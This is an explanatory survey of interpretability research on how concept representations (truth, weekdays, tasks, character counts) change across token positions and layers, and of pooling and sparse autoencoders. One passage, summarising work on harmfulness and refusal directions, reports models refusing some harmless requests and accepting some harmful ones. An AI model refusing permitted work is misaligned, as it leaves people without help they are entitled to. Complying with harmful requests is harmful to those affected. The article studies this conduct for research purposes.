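# Measuring how concept representations change across token positions in language models

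## What is measured when a concept is read at a token position?

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. The network computes a separate long list of numbers for each piece. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, search these lists for concepts such as which day of the week a sentence mentions or whether a statement is true. Because each piece has its own list, a concept may look different at different places in the text. Many studies examine only one place, often the end of the prompt. Whether their findings hold elsewhere in the text is now a separate research question, and it is harder to state clearly than it sounds.

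### From a text to a table of activations

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are short words, parts of longer words, or punctuation marks. A token's place in the sequence is its token position, *t*. Most current language models are transformers, which *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes. A transformer looks up a starting vector for each token and sends these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which fetches information from other positions, and a feedforward block, which then processes each position separately. Each block adds its result to the existing vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. At any depth, it is the sum of the starting vector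 and everything the earlier layers have added. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation is the vector $h_{t,\ell}$ at token position *t* and layer *ℓ*. It has hundreds of entries in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones.

Attention in these models is causal, which means that it only looks backwards. An attention head, one of several units that work side by side in the block, computes

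$$\sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, h_{j,\ell-1}\, W$$

where the weights $a_{t,j}$ are positive and add up to one, and the matrix $W$ comes from training. The sum stops at *t*. In "On Tuesday the shop closes early.", the activation at "Tuesday" is therefore the same whatever words come next, while the activation at the full stop can draw on the whole sentence. An activation also holds more than its own token. Elhage and colleagues believe that parts of the residual stream often carry information about other tokens in the text.

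One pass over a text yields a table of activations, with a row for each layer and a column for each token position. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, so a 16-token text gives 512 activations. In a single-position analysis, researchers draw conclusions about the concept from one column, often from just one cell.

### Reading a concept off an activation

The simplest way to read a concept assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores a high-level concept as a direction in activation space. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, an essay from the interpretability research company Goodfire, treats the direction as the concept and the distance an activation extends along it as the concept's intensity. Given a concept direction *u* of length one, the reading at position *t* is the projection $u \cdot h_{t,\ell}$, a single number that is positive when the activation's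 component along *u* points the same way as *u* and negative when it points the opposite way.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) distinguishes at least three meanings of the hypothesis. The first is that pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all differ by roughly the same vector. The second is that a linear formula can predict the concept from the activation. The third is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output and leaves the rest alone. The paper also proves that stretching and shearing the space of final-layer vectors changes lengths and angles but leaves every predicted probability the same, provided the output matrix is adjusted to compensate. Training therefore does not determine the inner product, which is the rule for computing lengths and angles. Researchers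 usually use the ordinary Euclidean one, and a projection depends partly on that choice.

To find a direction, researchers collect activations whose labels they know. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did this for truth in Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." They favour the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation of the false statements from that of the true ones. The alternative is to train a probe, a simple classifier or regression that predicts the label from the activation. A linear classifier divides the space with a flat boundary, and *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) uses the direction perpendicular to that boundary as the truth direction.

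The two methods can disagree. Suppose the statements also vary in some other feature, such as topic, whose direction is not at right angles to truth. Logistic regression, a common kind of probe, tilts its boundary to keep that feature from interfering. The tilted direction sorts the training examples well without being the direction along which truth varies. Marks and Tegmark found the difference of means about as accurate as the other probes, and more effective when they used the direction to change how the model treated a statement. Whichever method supplies it, the direction comes from activations at some position in some kind of prompt, and using it anywhere else is an extrapolation. (Sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite each activation as a sum of a few learned directions, invite the same extrapolation when researchers give each direction one meaning for a whole text.)

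Principal component analysis (PCA) needs no labels. It finds the direction along which activations vary most, then the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. Plotting the activations along the first two directions, or components, gives a two-dimensional view of them. These directions can depend on the token position. Marks and Tegmark used activations at the full stop, where the first two components separated true statements from false ones in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models. When they used the last word instead, the leading components sometimes grouped statements by that word, so that all those ending in "China" formed one cluster, whether true or false.

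### Days of the week on a circle

Some concepts do not fit on a line at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, gave the open models Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", for all seven days and for spans of one to seven days, and took the activations at the day's own token. PCA showed the days on a circle. To read the day off that circle they trained a probe with two outputs. Number the days from α = 0 for Monday to α = 6 for Sunday, and the probe's target is the point

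$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right).$$

Without the second coordinate, the reading is ambiguous, because Tuesday and Sunday both have a first coordinate of 0.62. The model also uses the circle in its computation, since moving an activation to another day's point on the circle shifted the model's top answer to match.

Circles like this count against the claim that every concept has its own one-dimensional line. They are still linear in a weaker sense, which Engels and colleagues accept, because each circle lies in a plane.

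A concept manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which the values of a concept lie in order. To construct one, researchers typically average the activations for each value and draw a smooth curve through these averages, called centroids. For weekdays, the curve passes through seven centroids and is interpolated between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) looked for activations between the centroids. After they removed the shift caused by the surrounding text, Llama-3.1-8B's activations on ordinary web text fell into seven clusters, one per day. The days do lie in circular order, but that order alone does not make the circle a continuous scale of time.

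A high probe score also doesn't prove that a model represents a quantity along a straight line. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters since the last line break, which it needs to wrap text at a fixed width. A linear regression recovers this count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. But the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 trace a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance takes six dimensions.

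### Down the layers and along the text

Readings change along both axes of the table, layer and position. At a later layer in the same position, the model has processed the same text further. At a later position in the same layer, it has more text to draw on but has gone through the same number of steps.

Marks and Tegmark compared statements about cities with their negations in LLaMA-2-13B. In early layers, the direction from false to true for the statements was opposite to the one for their negations. The two directions then became perpendicular, and in late layers they aligned. These changes all occurred at one token position, so a researcher who compared an early layer at one token with a late layer at another could mistake them for an effect of position.

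The choices of layer and token position also interact. In the weekday arithmetic task studied by Engels and colleagues, the model copies the day from the day's token to the final token at around layers 15 to 17. Comparing those two positions at layer 10 could easily miss the day at the final token, while comparing them at layer 20 should find it.

### Three kinds of change along a text

Even with the layer held fixed, "the representation changes across positions" can describe three quite different experiments.

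One method is to ask the same question after increasing amounts of context. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They put a yes/no question and one of its two possible answers after either an empty prompt or a conversation of several turns, and took the activation at the answer token, "Yes" or "No". The question and answer token stay the same, and only the preceding text changes. Because attention is causal, later text can't change an earlier activation, so the comparison is between separate copies of the question, each at its own position after a different amount of text.

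Another method tracks words that recur in a text. *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) fed Llama-3.1-8B long sequences of everyday words such as "apple" and "bird", in which a hidden grid determined which word could follow which. It averaged each word's activations over the most recent 50 tokens and repeated this as the sequence grew. The method measures how the words' representations are arranged relative to each other, which doesn't require a concept direction. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) replicates this approach and scores how close together the representations are for words that are neighbours in the hidden structure. Because each average spans 50 tokens, the method shows the representations at a given stage of the text rather than at a particular token.

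The character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku is a running state with a correct value at every token. It rises with each token until the line ends, then starts over. Reading such a state at each successive token of a single text gives a trajectory, an ordered series of activations or projections. A flat trajectory for the character count would mean that the probe had failed. When a user asks Gemma a basic science question after a long chat, a flat trajectory is desirable because the right answer has not changed.

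### A changed value or a changed encoding

Suppose a reading changes across three token positions in a story about a shop. The activations have two entries, and the concept direction is fixed at *u* = (1, 0). A positive reading means "open" and a negative one means "closed".

| Position | Activation | Length | Projection onto *u* |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (4, 3) | 5 | 4 |
| Second | (0, 5) | 5 | 0 |
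| Third | (−4, 3) | 5 | −4 |

The reading changes from 4 to −4 while the vector's length stays the same. The obvious explanation is that the value changed: the shop was open, then the text was unclear, and now the shop is closed.

Alternatively, the direction that encodes "open" may have changed. Suppose the model stores "open" along the unit vectors (1, 0) at the first position, (0.6, 0.8) at the second and (−0.28, 0.96) at the third. Projecting each activation onto the direction for its position then gives 4 every time (at the third position, 1.12 + 2.88), so the model represents the shop as open throughout. Or the surrounding text may have added an offset unrelated to the shop, (−4, 2) by the second position and (−8, 0) by the third. That would produce the same three activations, again with a constant value for "open". All three accounts fit the numbers exactly, so measuring the same activations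 more precisely would not help to choose between them.

Controlling the value does help. Suppose a researcher can write either "open" or "closed" at the third position without changing the earlier text, and that "closed" would have been (−4, 3) at the first position. If the encoding is stable, the readings for "open" and "closed" are 4 and −4. With the offset, they are −4 and −12. With the turned encoding, they are −4 and −1.76, so "open" scores below "closed".

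Gupta and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on the days of the week. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that ended in a day and replaced that day with each of the other six. Across excerpts, the activations for any one day had a spread of 0.65 times the radius of the circle. Most of this spread arose because each context shifted all seven days together, largely preserving their arrangement and orientation. Subtracting the common shift reduced the spread to 0.23 times the radius. Projecting a single day's activation onto a fixed direction would therefore have measured the effects of the day and the context together.

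For truth, labels serve some of the same purpose. In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements of the form "*x* is larger than *y*" points the opposite way from the one for "*x* is smaller than *y*", although Marks and Tegmark knew which statements were true in both sets. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two sets share a direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that the 13B result may come from another feature that correlates positively with truth in one set and negatively in the other, rather than from a flip in how the model encodes truth. This adds a fourth possible explanation to the shop example, that *u* never measured "open".

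Conversations are harder because no single word determines what the model treats as true. Lampinen and colleagues fitted a "factuality" direction on questions in an empty prompt, then told Gemma 3 27B that it was opposite day and showed it a few reversed answers. After that, false answers to science questions scored as more factual than true ones. If the value being measured is the truth about the world, the value stayed the same and its encoding flipped. But the direction may have tracked the value correctly both times if that value is the answer the current game calls for, a reading the researchers find plausible for opposite day. They then fitted a direction that holds up under that prompt, which still flipped for some questions in longer conversations. They attribute this to the role the model was playing rather than to a change in its beliefs.

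## When is a reading at one position enough, and what can it miss?

Researchers who read a concept at one position usually choose the last token of the prompt or the one before it. The simplest reason is that each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. *Follow the Features* (2026), which selects training examples by their sparse-autoencoder features, reads each example at its last token for this reason. Averaging over all the tokens instead produced a model that scored 1.96% rather than 2.24% on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following.

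The model also computes its next output at the last token, so an experimenter who changes the activation there knows how the change reaches the answer. A change at an earlier token spreads to every later position that attends to it, so its effect is harder to trace. Reading at a fixed position also makes prompts comparable. If every prompt ends in "A:", the activations at the colon all come from the same token in the same role and differ only because of the text before it.

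These arguments are weaker than they seem, because the last token can attend to everything but the model may not have copied everything there yet. In the weekday task, for instance, the day reaches the last token only in the middle layers.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared the last token with pooling, which combines the activations or readings from many tokens into one. They used LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it, and tested two concepts, truth (whether an answer is true) and sentiment (whether a review is positive). Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random positive example gets a higher reading than a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance. AUROC at the last token was between 0.957 and 0.983. Taking the highest reading over all tokens lowered it by 0.04 to 0.10 for both concepts in all three models.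 Averaging the activations lowered it by about 0.01 for truth and raised it by about 0.01 for sentiment, though none of the gains was statistically significant after correction. The last token was significantly better in eight of the 12 comparisons and never significantly worse.

That is good evidence for the last token when the question is whether a short text as a whole has some property. It doesn't settle the general case, because objections to reading one position make four different claims:

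- The concept may extend over many tokens, with only part of it at each.
- It may be present at some tokens and absent from others.
- The chosen token may have a special role, such as ending the user's turn, that affects what its activation contains.
- A direction or shape found at one position may not fit the activations at another.

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for the rest.

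### Content spread over a generated text

Wang, Isola and Cheung tested whether a single token holds as much of a text's meaning as many tokens together in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (ICML 2026). They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B, prompted it to imagine each scene, and took the final-layer activations at the first 128 tokens it generated. A separate vision model, DINOv2, processed the captioned pictures, which Qwen3-14B was not given.

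If the activations capture what the scenes look like, captions of similar pictures should have similar activations. Let $u_i$ be the language model's vector for caption *i* and $v_i$ the vision model's vector for its picture. Wang and colleagues computed the similarity of every pair in each model,

$$K_{ij} = u_i \cdot u_j, \qquad L_{ij} = v_i \cdot v_j,$$

and scored how well the two tables of similarities agreed. The score, called centred kernel alignment, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for unrelated tables.

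The average over all 128 tokens scored 0.411, while the best single position scored 0.291. When each generation was split into thirds, mixtures of the three averages scored higher than any one of them. The same pattern held when mathematics problems, science questions or protein names replaced the captions, each with its own reference model or solutions.

The gap between 0.411 and 0.291 probably makes a single token look less informative than it can be. The "best single position" is the same in all 1,024 texts, but the 60th token may be a place name in one text and "the" in another. A token chosen for its content in each text might do better.

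Content can also be spread across tokens in two ways. Different tokens may hold different parts of the scene, or each may hold the same content with its own noise. Averaging helps in both cases. Wang and colleagues favour the first explanation. They found that adding random noise to the average lowered its score when captions and pictures matched but not when they shuffled the pairs, so smoothing alone doesn't raise the score. But noisy copies of the same content would give the same result. Mixing descriptions of three different regions of one image also raised the score, which shows that combining different content helps, but not that ordinary tokens divide the content up in this way.

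The result applies to text that the model has written. When Wang and colleagues averaged over the tokens of the prompt instead, the average scored 0.184, no better than the best single tokens near the prompt's end. Representations at early prompt tokens can't include information from later in the caption, so including them can dilute the average. Many concept studies use representations from prompts, and this paper gives no reason to average over tokens in that case.

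One test gives a reason to distrust the last token of a generated text. The researchers measured how often a caption's nearest neighbour in the language model was also its nearest neighbour in the vision model. The two matched for 5.2% of captions when the language model's representation was averaged over the generation, 2.2% when it came from the caption's last token, and 0.8% when it came from the generation's last token. Each generation stopped after 128 tokens, sometimes in mid-sentence, so its last token was often just the point where the text was cut off.

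### A task that appears at the colon

Some information seems to be usable only at particular tokens. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) studied how a model represents a task it must infer from examples. Their prompts listed pairs such as a word and its antonym, with "Q:" before each question and "A:" before each answer, and ended with a new question followed by "A:". They tested Gemma 3 (4, 12 and 27 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4, 8 and 14 billion).

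The researchers copied the activation at the final colon over the activation at the same position in a prompt without examples. If the model then produced an antonym, the activation had encoded the task. They call such an activation a task vector. Across 14 simple tasks, vectors from the final colon usually got the model to perform the task, and they worked better when the original prompt contained more examples.

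They repeated the experiment with activations from the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A", searching for the best layer each time. In most tasks these activations restored almost nothing, but a linear probe could identify the task almost perfectly from each. Vocabulary differences between tasks may explain part of the probe's success, though it stayed accurate on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary.

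Whether the task is "represented" at the line break depends on the test. A probe can distinguish the tasks using the activations there, but intervening on those activations doesn't make the model perform the task. A study that used only one of these methods at a single position would miss the other result.

The right position also changes as the model writes. Some prompts contained two or three different tasks in a row, such as giving the antonym of one word and then naming the maker of a product. A vector from the colon restored only the first task. To restore the next one, Li and colleagues had to copy the activation at the comma before its answer. This gave the right next answer in 46%, 30% and 41% of cases in the three Gemma models, from smallest to largest, and had almost no effect on any answers after that. Replacing the comma's activation with the colon's worked less than 1% of the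 time.

A failed transfer is weaker evidence than a successful one. In Gemma, task vectors for two counting tasks recovered less than half the accuracy that the examples themselves gave, even with 32 examples. Counting may need information at several tokens or layers, and Li and colleagues note that their method changes only one token at one layer. The result also depends on which position receives the activation. Activations from the colon after "Q" partly restored some tasks when the researchers moved them to the final colon, so they contained usable information that had little effect at its original position.

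Information about truth is also stronger at some tokens than at others. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) trained probes to detect errors in model-generated answers. The signal was strong right after the prompt, weakened as the answer went on, and peaked again at the exact answer tokens, the words that state the answer. It rose again towards the end but stayed below that peak. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) therefore centres its analysis on these tokens, such as "Columbia" in an answer about the capital of South Carolina.

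The good results that Sadeghi and Becker got at the last token are consistent with this, because their texts consisted of a question and a reference answer, with nothing after the answer. If a model goes on to explain its answer for another paragraph, the answer ends up far from the last token.

### Two tokens after the same instruction

Two tokens can both have access to a whole instruction without being equally good places to take a reading. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared two such tokens in Llama-2-Chat 7B, Llama-3-Instruct 8B and Qwen2-Instruct 7B. The first was the last token of the user's instruction, and the second was the last of the formatting tokens between the instruction and the model's reply.

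A model usually refuses harmful requests and accepts harmless ones, so most examples can't show whether an activation reflects harmfulness or refusal. The researchers looked at the exceptions, harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these exceptions mostly grouped with those for requests that were harmful or harmless like them. At the final formatting token, they grouped with those for requests that had received the same response. Someone who read activations only at the final token could easily label a direction "harmful" when it tracks refusal.

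Some tokens also have unusually large activations because of their role. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) traced all eight tokens of "Summer is warm. Winter is cold." through models with different mixtures of ordinary attention and linear attention, which takes less compute. Very large values appeared mainly at "Summer" and the first full stop. Both act as attention sinks, tokens that receive a lot of attention largely regardless of their meaning. Such large values can distort a reading at a single position, and just one can dominate the mean of a short text.

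### Choosing the token by attention

The choice of token can determine whether a concept seems steerable at all. Steering here means adding a concept direction to the model's activations so that the concept shows up in its output. Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) tested this in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, using 512 concepts in five classes: fears, places a person loves, personas, fields of expertise and moods.

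For each concept, the researchers used 400 prompts that asked Llama-3.1-8B for its thoughts on a general statement. Half began with an instruction, such as to personify someone who is afraid of marriage. At each layer, the researchers used a learning method called a recursive feature machine to find the direction that best separated the two halves. All the prompts ended with the same four tokens, which introduce the assistant's turn: an opening marker, the word "assistant", a closing marker and a line break. The researchers extracted directions at each of these tokens, then added them at every position while the model answered five questions. GPT-4o judged whether the answers showed the concept, and the researchers used the result from the best of several steering strengths.

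The table gives the resulting success rates in per cent.

| Token | Fears | Loved places | Personas | Experts | Moods | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening marker | 74.5 | 76.7 | 46.4 | 36.3 | 72.5 | 61.3 |
| "assistant" | 9.3 | 6.7 | 24.7 | 13.5 | 78.8 | 26.6 |
| Closing marker | 10.3 | 20.0 | 62.5 | 54.7 | 99.0 | 49.3 |
| Line break | 12.1 | 23.3 | 33.4 | 33.9 | 96.9 | 39.9 |
| Chosen by attention | 72.7 | 77.9 | 62.7 | 78.6 | 99.0 | 78.2 |

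All four tokens come after the whole prompt, so these differences can't be explained by how much of the prompt each token has access to. Moving one token later, from the opening marker to "assistant", cuts the success rate for fears from 74.5% to 9.3%. Earlier work on the same concepts used the closing marker throughout. From readings at that marker alone, one would have concluded that Llama-3.1-8B has hardly any usable directions for fears.

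The last row shows the rates when attention selects the token. At each layer ℓ, the method takes whichever of the four tokens attends most to the instruction at the start of the prompt:

$$t_\ell = \arg\max_{t}\ \max_{p}\ \sum_{j=1}^{P} a^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$$

Here $a^{(\ell)}_{t,j}(p)$ is the attention from token *t* to token *j* in prompt *p*, and the instruction occupies the first *P* tokens. The idea is that a token that attends strongly to "personify someone who is afraid of marriage" is more likely to have that concept in its activation.

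The attention rule raises the average from 61.3%, for the best fixed token, to 78.2%. Using the best fixed token for each class, without choosing layer by layer, would achieve much of that gain, with an average of 73.5%. Most of the remaining gain comes from the experts. However, finding the best token for a class requires running the whole evaluation several times, which the attention rule avoids.

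The improvement from token choice is also somewhat sensitive to how the tokens are ranked. Ranking them by their average attention over prompts, rather than by the maximum, lowers the overall rate to 73.1% and the rate for loved places from 77.9% to 52.7%. Davarmanesh and colleagues reach about 95%, but that further improvement comes from replacing yes-or-no labels with the amount of each token's attention to the instruction, not from token choice.

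This method still reads one token per layer, so it is an improved form of single-position analysis. A direction extracted at one token and added at every position produced the intended mood 99% of the time, which is evidence against the broad claim that findings from one position never transfer to others.

There may be no universal rule for picking tokens. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tries thirteen signals for finding informative positions, including the model's uncertainty about the next token, attention patterns and activation size. High values of a signal can mark the relevant tokens in one case and low values in another, so the paper has to set each signal's direction separately for each dataset and model.

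### What pooling keeps and what it loses

Pooling avoids having to choose a token, but there are many ways to pool. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) compares probes that use the average reading, the highest reading, the highest average over a sliding window, and weighted averages. In attention pooling, as described in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a trained vector scores each token, the scores are converted to weights that add up to one, and a linear classifier takes the weighted average as input.

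For a fixed direction *u* and a text of *T* tokens, it makes no difference whether one averages the activations first or the readings afterwards:

$$u \cdot \left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_t\right) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u \cdot h_t$$

Reading each token first is still more useful because it records where in the text the score came from. "Max pooling" is more ambiguous. In some papers it means taking the highest reading at any token, and in others, including Wang and colleagues' paper, it means taking the largest value of each vector entry across tokens. The second method can produce a vector that doesn't occur at any token.

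Max pooling suits concepts that show up strongly in a few places. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) looked for environmental, social and governance content in text. The last token worked best for environmental content, which was the easiest to detect, and entry-wise max pooling worked best for social and governance content. The paper suggests that the last token summarises an easy sentence well enough, while harder ones depend on a few strong signals elsewhere. However, a single outlier can determine the result of max pooling.

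Averaging also discards the order of the readings. In the shop story, where the shop is open and later closed, the readings are 4, 0 and −4. A shop that is closed and later open might give −4, 0 and 4. Both sequences have an average of 0, a maximum of 4 and a highest two-token sliding-window average of 2, so these pooling methods can't distinguish the two stories. The last reading is −4 in the first story and 4 in the second, so it correctly indicates whether the shop is closed or open at the end.

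Individual activations depend on word order, so averaging them keeps some effects of word order but loses the order of the activations themselves. Shuffling finished activations removes the pattern along the text but leaves their average unchanged. When Wang and colleagues instead shuffled the words and ran the model again, the agreement with the vision model fell but stayed above chance.

That order was informative in their data, where agreement with the vision model changed as Qwen3-14B moved from a generic opening to repeating the prompt, recalling facts and describing the scene. Inserting "Let me recall what I know" at the start of an answer produced a sharp rise in agreement, although the phrase contains no information about the scene. An average over the whole answer would show whether agreement was higher or lower overall, but not when it changed.

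### Questions that one position can answer

A reading at one position can show that information is available there. If a probe at the final colon identifies the task in prompts it wasn't trained on, the activation at that colon contains enough information to identify it, whatever the other tokens contain. A failed probe or intervention shows much less, because the information may be at another token, at another layer or in a form the method can't read.

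One position is also enough to test what drives the next output. The last token is the natural choice for this, and changing the activation there gives stronger evidence than a probe does. One position is also enough to compare prompts, layers or models, provided the prompts share a format and the chosen token has the same role in each. The last token is a sensible default for measuring the overall sentiment or truth of a short text, but pooling across positions is worth trying when the relevant words may be far from the end or the model wrote the text itself.

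Researchers need readings at several positions to find out when a concept appears, how long it stays and whether it changes. They also need them to check that a curve used for manifold steering fits the concept at other tokens, or that a direction has one meaning throughout a text, since factuality directions in Gemma 3 27B reversed.

One can apply the original direction at a second position and also fit a new one there. If the old direction fails and the new one works, the information is present in a different form. If both fail, a linear probe can't read it there. Sadeghi and Becker found that their last-token directions worked poorly across all tokens, but they did not fit new directions to those tokens, so their result can't distinguish missing information from a different encoding. Li and colleagues got a clearer result in Gemma 3 27B. Probes trained at the other formatting tokens identified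 tasks at the final colon perfectly for the simple tasks and about 75 to 80% of the time for tasks on lists, where chance was 6%, so the task's identity, at least, had much the same form at the colon as at the other formatting tokens.

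## Do the statistics of activations stay the same along a sequence?

Whether a direction fitted at one token works at another depends partly on whether activations have similar statistics at both. A series is stationary if its statistics, such as its average, its spread and the correlation between neighbours, are the same throughout. If activations were stationary, a threshold or centroid from token 50 should also work at token 500. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) tested for stationarity in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, using text from the Pile, a large English collection of web pages, books, papers and code. The paper concluded that activations are far from stationary and that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a poor match for them. Its measurements strongly support the first conclusion but give weaker support to the second.

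### Three measurements

Intrinsic dimension here means the number of directions that activations at one position occupy. To estimate it, Lubana and colleagues took the activation at position *t* from *M* different texts, scaled each to length one and computed

$$d(t) = \frac{M(M-1)}{\sum_{i \ne j} \left(x_t^{(i)} \cdot x_t^{(j)}\right)^2}.$$

This is one divided by the average squared cosine between two texts' activations. It equals *k* if the activations spread evenly over *k* perpendicular directions, and 1 if they all point the same way.

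The dimension rose steadily with position. For comparison, the researchers built a stationary surrogate by shuffling the positions within each text. This keeps the same activations but gives every position the same mixture of them. The surrogate's dimension stayed nearly constant. The researchers take the rise in the original data to mean that activations hold more information, and need more concepts to explain them, as context builds up.

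The rise may have another explanation, because the formula doesn't subtract the average activation. Suppose half of every activation's squared length lies along one direction that all texts share, and the other half is spread evenly over 100 other directions. The formula then gives about 4. If the shared direction's part falls to a fifth of the squared length, the formula gives about 22, although the activations still occupy the same 101 directions. So the rise is good evidence that the statistics change with position, but weaker evidence that the number of concepts grows.

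Autocorrelation measures how similar an activation is to earlier ones in the same text. Lubana and colleagues used the cosine similarity between the activation at token *t* and the activations 5 to 20 tokens earlier. In a stationary series, this similarity depends only on the lag, which is the distance between the two tokens. The surrogate for this measure replaces each similarity with the average over all pairs at the same lag, so its values don't change with position. The real values differed noticeably from one position to another.

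The third quantity is how much of an activation its own past can explain. After subtracting an average activation, the researchers took the *w* activations before *t* and found the combination $c_t$ of them that comes closest to $x_t$. The explained share is

$$\frac{\sum_{k} \mathrm{Var}(c_{t,k})}{\sum_{k} \mathrm{Var}(x_{t,k})},$$

where *k* runs over the vector's entries and the variances are across texts. A context of 500 tokens explained up to 80%.

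That figure describes how well earlier vectors can be combined to fit $x_t$, not how well they predict it, because the calculation uses $x_t$ itself to choose the combination. With 500 earlier vectors to combine, some fit is expected even if they are unrelated to $x_t$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 entries, so 500 random directions would explain about 22% of a vector that was equally likely to point in any direction. Activations from an unrelated text would probably explain more than that, since real activations are concentrated in some directions. The figure also measures dependence between tokens, not stationarity. Neighbouring values in a stationary series can be closely related, provided the relation is the same throughout.

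These measurements cover whole activations, whose statistics can change while the representation of a particular concept, such as the direction for truth or the circle of weekdays, stays exactly the same. Still, given these results, we can't assume by default that positions are interchangeable.

### The assumption inside a sparse autoencoder

An SAE approximates each activation $x_t$ as $Dz_t$. The columns of *D* are learned directions, called features, and the code $z_t$ lists how much of each feature to use, with most entries zero. Training minimises a sum over tokens,

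$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \lVert x_t - D z_t \rVert^2 + \lambda R(z_t) \right),$$

where *R* penalises codes that use too many features or too much of them.

Lubana and colleagues give this sum a Bayesian reading. Minimising a loss is the same as finding the most probable answer when probability is proportional to $e^{-\text{loss}}$. The error term then plays the part of the likelihood, and the penalty becomes a prior, a statement of which codes are plausible before anyone sees the data:

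$$P(z_1, \ldots, z_T) \propto e^{-\lambda \sum_t R(z_t)} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} e^{-\lambda R(z_t)}.$$

If a probability splits into one factor per token, the tokens are independent. Each factor is also the same function, so every token has the same distribution. The number of active features should therefore be distributed the same way at token 5 and token 500. This is hard to reconcile with a dimension that rises along the text and activations that depend heavily on earlier ones.

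The algebra is right, but inference depends on the data as well as the prior. The summed loss doesn't penalise an SAE for giving neighbouring tokens similar codes, and an SAE can be expected to do so because attention has already mixed the context into each activation. Ordinary regression also sums errors as if observations were independent, and it can still recover the right slope from correlated data.

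The objection to constant sparsity depends on the type of SAE. A TopK SAE uses exactly *K* features at every token, so it can't use more at later tokens. A BatchTopK SAE can, because it fixes only the average number over a batch.

Lubana and colleagues prove that if the activations near some point vary in more than *K* directions, an SAE with a budget of *K* features can keep its error low only by switching features within that small neighbourhood. This is because any fixed set of *K* features can only reconstruct points in a flat region of *K* dimensions.

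If activations lie on a patch of curved surface and an SAE can use only one feature at a time, each feature covers points along a line, so the SAE has to divide the patch into strips. Two activations just either side of a boundary are almost identical, but their codes share no features. Something similar may cause feature splitting, in which an SAE divides what looks like one concept among several features.

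It is less clear whether real SAEs are in this position. The proof concerns local dimension, the number of directions in which activations vary around a single point. The measured *d*(*t*) describes their overall spread, which can be very different. For example, the character-count curve in Claude 3.5 Haiku spans six dimensions in total but is one-dimensional at every point. A rising *d*(*t*) therefore doesn't show that local dimension has exceeded the number of features an SAE can use per token. But those features have to cover everything in the activation at once, including topic, grammar and the current word, and the studies described below allow about 20 per token. Local dimension could well exceed 20, but nobody has measured it in these experiments.

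### How much an ordinary SAE loses

Ignoring time does little harm to an SAE's reconstruction. Lubana and colleagues trained several SAEs on a billion activations from Gemma-2-2B. Their BatchTopK SAE explained 79% of the variance on web text, the same as the alternative they designed to account for time.

Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) test this more directly in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*. They corrected the reconstructions of ordinary trained SAEs by adding features that had been active at an earlier token, with a fitted weight for each feature. In Pythia-160M, a small open model, adding features from one token earlier reduced a BatchTopK SAE's remaining error by 0.89%, and adding features from 32 tokens earlier reduced it by 0.22%. In Gemma-2-2B, the reduction was about 0.40% at one token and 0.02% at 16. Adding features from unrelated documents did not reduce the error.

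The dependence on context is real, but an SAE that treats tokens separately already captures nearly everything this correction could add. The correction is narrow because each past feature can only contribute along its own direction. A method that combines features might recover more.

The same researchers showed that ordinary SAE features are not independent across tokens in practice, even though SAEs have a prior of independence. After a feature was active, they measured how far the activation's projection onto the feature's direction stayed above average, as a fraction of its rise at the active token. In natural documents, the median fraction across features was still above zero 512 tokens later. In documents spliced together from sentences from different sources, it fell to about zero well before that.

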